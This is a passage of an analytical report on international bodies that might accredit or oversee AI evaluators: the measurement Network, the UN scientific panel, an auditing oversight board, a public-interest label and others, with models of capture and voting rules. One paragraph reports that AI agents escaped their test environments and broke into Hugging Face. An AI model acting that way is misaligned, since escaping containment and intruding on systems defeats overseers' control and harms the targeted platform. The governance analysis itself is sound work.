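The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024, connects government institutes that test AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only developing country. The members try to agree on how to test models, but each government decides who does the testing.

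Its members completed their first best-practice guidance in 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British institute, lists four subjects:

1. Evaluators should define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that fit.
2. They should keep the model's settings and the scoring rules comparable between evaluations.
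3. They should keep improving their attempts to draw out the model's abilities, since a poor prompt can make a model look less capable than it is.
4. They should keep suitable logs and know how to find common bugs.

A laboratory that followed this advice would miss fewer faults by accident. But all four subjects are technical, and none covers who pays the laboratory or who can close it. A captured laboratory could follow every step while testing the demonstration copy that the ministry gave it.

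Three members also published shorter papers, parts of which would help with the welfare system. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole system instead of only the model, using realistic test environments and representative data. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to decide first which decision their results will inform, and to start with light tests to find out whether deeper ones are worthwhile. That would suit a legal-aid group with six readers. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil a future test. The exception makes sense for biological weapons, but a ministry could try to use it to withhold the score below which it rejects a claim.

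The UN has its own group of experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. The following February, it appointed the panel's 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They assess existing evidence and don't accredit evaluators or certify systems.

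The panel can still draw attention to a problem. In September 2026, as world leaders were gathering in New York, it published an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It could publicise research on welfare systems in the same way, but somebody else would first have to get access to the ministry and do the research.

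People have already questioned the panel's independence. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it assessed. These ties give a government that dislikes a report an easy way to dismiss it, although they don't prove that anyone softened a finding, and the panel's account of the OpenAI agents was unflattering.

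Governments can also put pressure on the panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments that take political realities into account. According to Oweke, institutions that fail to balance these needs lose their authority.

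### Bodies that could accredit or certify

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, suggests an oversight body for AI auditors that is closer to an accreditor, with a board that several governments could appoint and remove. No single minister could then dismiss the people who decide whether a laboratory is fit to evaluate. According to The Decoder, the paper's highest level of assurance, AAL-4, is supposed to be reliable enough to support international agreements, though it isn't yet feasible.

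The paper's lead author, Brundage, runs an organisation that promotes such audits. His *The Launch of AVERI* describes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute as a non-profit think tank that wants to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal". By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The target comes to $6.5 million a year, nearly as much as Brazil's initial allocation for AI trust and safety. The donors include Fathom, which promotes licensed evaluators, the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI, and current and former employees of leading AI companies. Brundage thinks the employees gave because they know what happens inside those companies and want more accountability. An international body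 with the same donors would still need to explain why people should not see it as part of the industry it oversees.

The Forum on Information and Democracy, which 11 civil-society groups and research centres founded in 2019, has proposed a voluntary label for AI that serves the public interest, similar to the Fairtrade mark on coffee. The scheme would follow ISEAL's Credibility Principles, and half of its representation would come from the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. That is less than those countries' share of the world's population, which is over four-fifths, but far more than their representation in the Network.

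A third possibility is the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which began on 23 September 2026 at an event in New York. UNICEF hosted the event with the non-profit Humane Intelligence and the UN Human Rights Office for more than 100 policymakers, researchers, funders and others (UNICEF, *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation*, 2026). UNICEF wanted evaluations to take account of children's ages, languages and circumstances, and to assess whether AI helps them learn as well as whether it harms them.

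A foundation of this kind could pay evaluators whom neither the developer nor the ministry had chosen. Before relying on it, the investigator should check its charter and accounts for the same signs of capture they would look for in a national body. UN agencies helped launch the foundation, which may increase its legitimacy but is not evidence that it is independent.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and his government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Officials wanted it to encourage joint innovation, help developing countries catch up, and coordinate rules and standards, but they didn't say who would test models. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative gives some idea of what it might support: testing based on a system's level of risk, a stronger voice for developing countries, and respect for the sovereignty of countries that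 buy AI from abroad. A government outside the Western groups could find that attractive. However, many of the developers under evaluation would be based in the host country, a conflict of interest that an organisation based in California would share.

### Five questions for every plan

| Plan | Who appoints and accredits evaluators | Who pays | Access | Part for people in the affected country | If their government objects |
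|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Each government runs its own institute; no accreditation | Member governments | Whatever each institute can negotiate | Through their own institute, if it belongs | The Network can't insist |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly appoints the panel; no accreditation | UN provides the secretariat | Existing research | Experts from different regions, serving as individuals | Panel can still publish |
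| Oversight body in *Frontier AI Auditing* | Board that several governments appoint and remove | Open question | Depends on the level of assurance | Mainly through governments, unless others get seats | Other governments can outvote it but can't open its files |
| Forum's label | The scheme's own governing body | Probably developers that apply | Whatever applicants accept | Half of representation from the Global South | Developer can still apply; ministry can withhold records |
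| Independent AI Evaluation Foundation | Check the charter | Check the accounts | By agreement | Check who chooses the tests | A foundation can't overrule it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Probably member states, if it takes on evaluation | Probably member states | By agreement | Mainly through governments | Objection would probably succeed |

The entries marked "probably" are guesses based on how similar organisations work. The plans differ most in who chooses the evaluators, but none could force an unwilling ministry to hand over its logs. An international agreement could change that only if the government had already signed it and expected to lose something by breaking it.

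### Who is missing

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent non-UN international AI initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly from the Global South, had joined none of them, and only seven countries had joined all seven.

The second figure is less striking than it sounds, because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, which has only seven members. The first figure is more informative, though it leaves out the UN's own work. Most of the 118 countries had adopted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. So they had some say over general principles but almost none in the groups where governments were beginning to discuss how to test advanced models.

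The newer groups are still small.

| Group | Countries | From Africa | From Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | 35, counting every EU state | 1 (Kenya) | 0 |
| September call, at launch | 20, plus the European Commission | 2 (Kenya, South Africa) | 0 |
| Paris Declaration | 9 | 1 (Sierra Leone) | 0 |

Even if every EU member counts as represented, 158 UN members have no place in the Network. A government may reasonably prefer to spend money on clinics rather than an institute. But absence affects testing, because members bring their own languages and concerns. Kenya, for example, brought tests on fraud and phishing, but no Latin American institute was there to suggest any tests.

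The most powerful countries are also missing from some of the lists. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the September call by 22 September. The United Kingdom, France and Japan later signed the weaker Paris Declaration, but the United States, China and India did not.

### American opposition and sovereignty

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The American objection has some merit, because a world body could be slow, could give autocracies a vote on American products, and would need secrets about advanced models that rival states would want to steal.

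Supporters can reply that evaluation doesn't require a world regulator. The United States belongs to the Network, and in September it agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. A development bank and a borrower can also write an evaluation into a loan without asking the General Assembly. This answers the fear of global government but doesn't secure American cooperation. Washington could discourage its companies from opening their models, or threaten tariffs as it did over European rules. A body without American support would find open-weight models easiest to test because anybody can download them. Many of those are Chinese, while the welfare system might use a closed American model.

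Other governments object on grounds of sovereignty. Deciding who gets a disability benefit is part of governing a country, and voters can't remove an international board that gets it wrong. The best reply is to limit what evaluators judge. They can count how often the system breaks the country's own benefit rules and leave the rules themselves to parliament. The government can also agree to the evaluation in advance, which is itself an exercise of sovereignty.

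That consent may not last. The International Atomic Energy Agency has far stronger legal rights than any AI evaluator, including the right to inspect regularly in most countries. Yet its agreement with Iran let Iran refuse particular inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran withdrew approval for several of the most experienced. The agency's director objected strongly but acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed this.

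An AI agreement should therefore limit how many evaluators a government can reject. Suppose a list has ten evaluators and two are captured. A random draw has a 20% chance of choosing a captured one. If the government can first reject three and chooses honest ones, the chance rises to 29%. If it can reject as many as it likes, it can leave only the two captured evaluators on the list.

### Northern control

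Some governments suspect that rich countries will present their own priorities as neutral science. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of advanced AI but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI, and South Korea's president proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits.

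This suspicion is partly about who controls the technology and partly about what evaluators look for. The Paris signatories wanted particular attention to cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control over AI. Those disasters would also kill people in poor countries, which have fewer hospitals and weaker defences, so they are not a purely Northern concern. But evaluation budgets are limited, and a country already harmed by fraud and wrongful benefit decisions may want to divide its budget differently.

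The Forum's label is meant to answer the objection by giving Southern members seats. Those seats would help most if the members could also choose tests and spend money. Otherwise, they might spend their time commenting on tests that Northern laboratories had already written, much as villagers struggled to raise their own concerns at palm-oil meetings. Coming from the South also doesn't make a member independent. "Global South" usually includes China, a major AI power, and often wealthy Gulf monarchies, and a minister from a poor country doesn't necessarily represent its welfare claimants. A scheme could reserve some of the Southern seats for organisations that receive no money from governments or developers, although few such organisations survive in some countries.

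### Rival certificates

If an American-led body and a Chinese-led body both certified models, each would be tempted to be lenient with its own side's models. Buyers could then choose between certificates, and a captured ministry could pick the more convenient one, as governments do with friendly election observers. Agreements to recognise each other's certificates would make this worse if neither side checked the other's work.

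But rivals also have a reason to look hard for each other's faults. In September 2025 the American institute in the Network reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The commerce secretary cited the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. That is a good reason to read the report sceptically, but DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests.

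A rival's bias can make its approval more valuable. Suppose, as before, that 60% of systems are sound. A friendly evaluator passes every sound system and 80% of faulty ones. A rival passes only 10% of faulty systems but, out of hostility, fails 40% of sound ones.

| Evaluator | Chance that a passed system is sound | Chance that a failed system is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 65% | 0% |
| Rival | 90% | 40% |

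A rival's pass is much stronger evidence than a friend's, and adding a friend's pass to it raises the chance that the system is sound only slightly, to 92%. A friend's fail is conclusive here, but a rival's fail leaves considerable doubt. The investigator could therefore accept a rival's pass and ask a third evaluator to repeat the tests that led to a rival's fail.

Evaluation by rival blocs works only if the evaluators get access. Developers of closed models have little reason to invite a hostile evaluator, and their governments may forbid it. A government allied with both blocs, or dependent on both for aid, might also persuade them not to evaluate its systems.

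### Captured governments on the board

An international board can itself include captured governments. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy, supported the September call. A board that excluded all such governments would have little influence where capture is worst, so it would probably include some members who want to protect one another's systems.

How much harm captured members could do depends on the voting rule. Suppose nine member governments each have one vote, and each has a 30% chance of being captured, independently of the others. Captured members always vote to keep bad evaluators and remove honest ones, and the other members always do the reverse. The number of captured members $K$ has a binomial distribution. If removing an evaluator takes $v$ votes, captured members can block the removal of a bad evaluator when $K \ge 10 - v$, and can remove an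 honest one when $K \ge v$.

| Votes needed to remove an evaluator | Chance that captured members can protect a bad one | Chance that they can remove an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 27% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 27% | 3% |
| 9 | 96% | Almost none |

Requiring unanimity would make it almost impossible to remove a captured evaluator, though governments often like it because it protects their sovereignty. A simple majority is a reasonable compromise. Under that rule, captured members would control the body 10% of the time, compared with 30% if a single government with the same risk of capture ran it alone.

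The advantage disappears if governments vote as a bloc. If five of the nine always vote together and have a 30% chance of being captured together, captured members will control the board 30% of the time, however the other four vote. The founders should therefore pay more attention to alliances than to the number of member governments. They could bar a government from voting on evaluators of systems it uses, though two ministers could easily evade this rule by agreeing to protect each other's systems. They could also publish every vote and give some seats to people whom no government appoints.

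### Two plans in the imagined country

The oversight body and the Forum's label could help the investigator most. The oversight body would take control of accreditation away from the ministry, and the label would guarantee poorer countries a share of control. The Network and the UN panel don't accredit anyone, and the other two plans depend too much on rules and founders' choices.

If the oversight body existed, its board could accredit the foreign institute, and perhaps also the honest local laboratory that lost its licence for giving a failing result to a system the ministry had bought. Accreditation would give a judge or lender a reason to take their reports seriously, whatever the national accreditor thought of them.

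The plan's first problem would be its scope. Brundage defines frontier AI auditing as a check on the claims, systems and practices of the developers of the most advanced AI, but the ministry is a deployer. An auditor could confirm all the developer's claims about its model and never learn that the ministry was rejecting claimants who hadn't seen a text message. The body would need to cover public deployers as well, which governments on its board might resist because they are deployers themselves.

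Even with a wider scope, the institute would need the ministry's permission. The earlier formula for the chance of a correction shows how much this matters. Suppose that international accreditation of the evaluator that claimants preferred makes a court 80% likely, rather than 60%, to order a correction once claimants sue, and makes the lender 50% likely, rather than 30%, to insist on one. Suppose also that a binding loan condition raises the chance of access from 50% to 80%.

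| Situation | Chance that the ministry corrects the system |
|---|---|
| Neither accreditation nor loan condition | 31% |
| International accreditation only | 40% |
| Loan condition on access only | 49% |
| Both | 63% |

These inputs are guesses, but accreditation can't help an evaluator who is never given access. It would help even less if the courts were also captured.

A developer can apply for the label without the ministry's approval, which is useful if it hopes to sell the system abroad. But a developer that knows its system is faulty has little reason to apply. Suppose the evaluation costs $300,000, the label would bring in $1 million of extra profit, and honest evaluators miss 10% of faults. A developer with a sound system expects to gain $700,000 by applying. One with a faulty system has only a 10% chance of getting the label and expects to lose $200,000. Foreign buyers would benefit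 because the label would let them tell the two developers apart, but the claimants with the faulty system would get no evaluation.

A developer that didn't know about the fault might still apply, and the evaluators could then discover the fault. But the developer might instead submit the version it sells to foreign customers, get the label, and let the ministry advertise it, unless the label named the version and country it covered. The ministry could also nominate friendly charities for the scheme's Southern seats, and those charities might argue for standards that ignored wrongful rejections.

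A loan condition could make either plan more useful. With the oversight body, the development bank could insist on an accredited evaluator and full access. With the label, it could refuse to pay until the ministry's own version had passed, so a developer with a faulty system could no longer opt out. But the bank is also subject to political pressure, and it might accept a weaker condition if the developer's home government were a major shareholder and wanted the sale. The investigator should try to get the terms into the loan agreement before the ministry chooses a supplier, while no shareholder yet has a particular company to protect.
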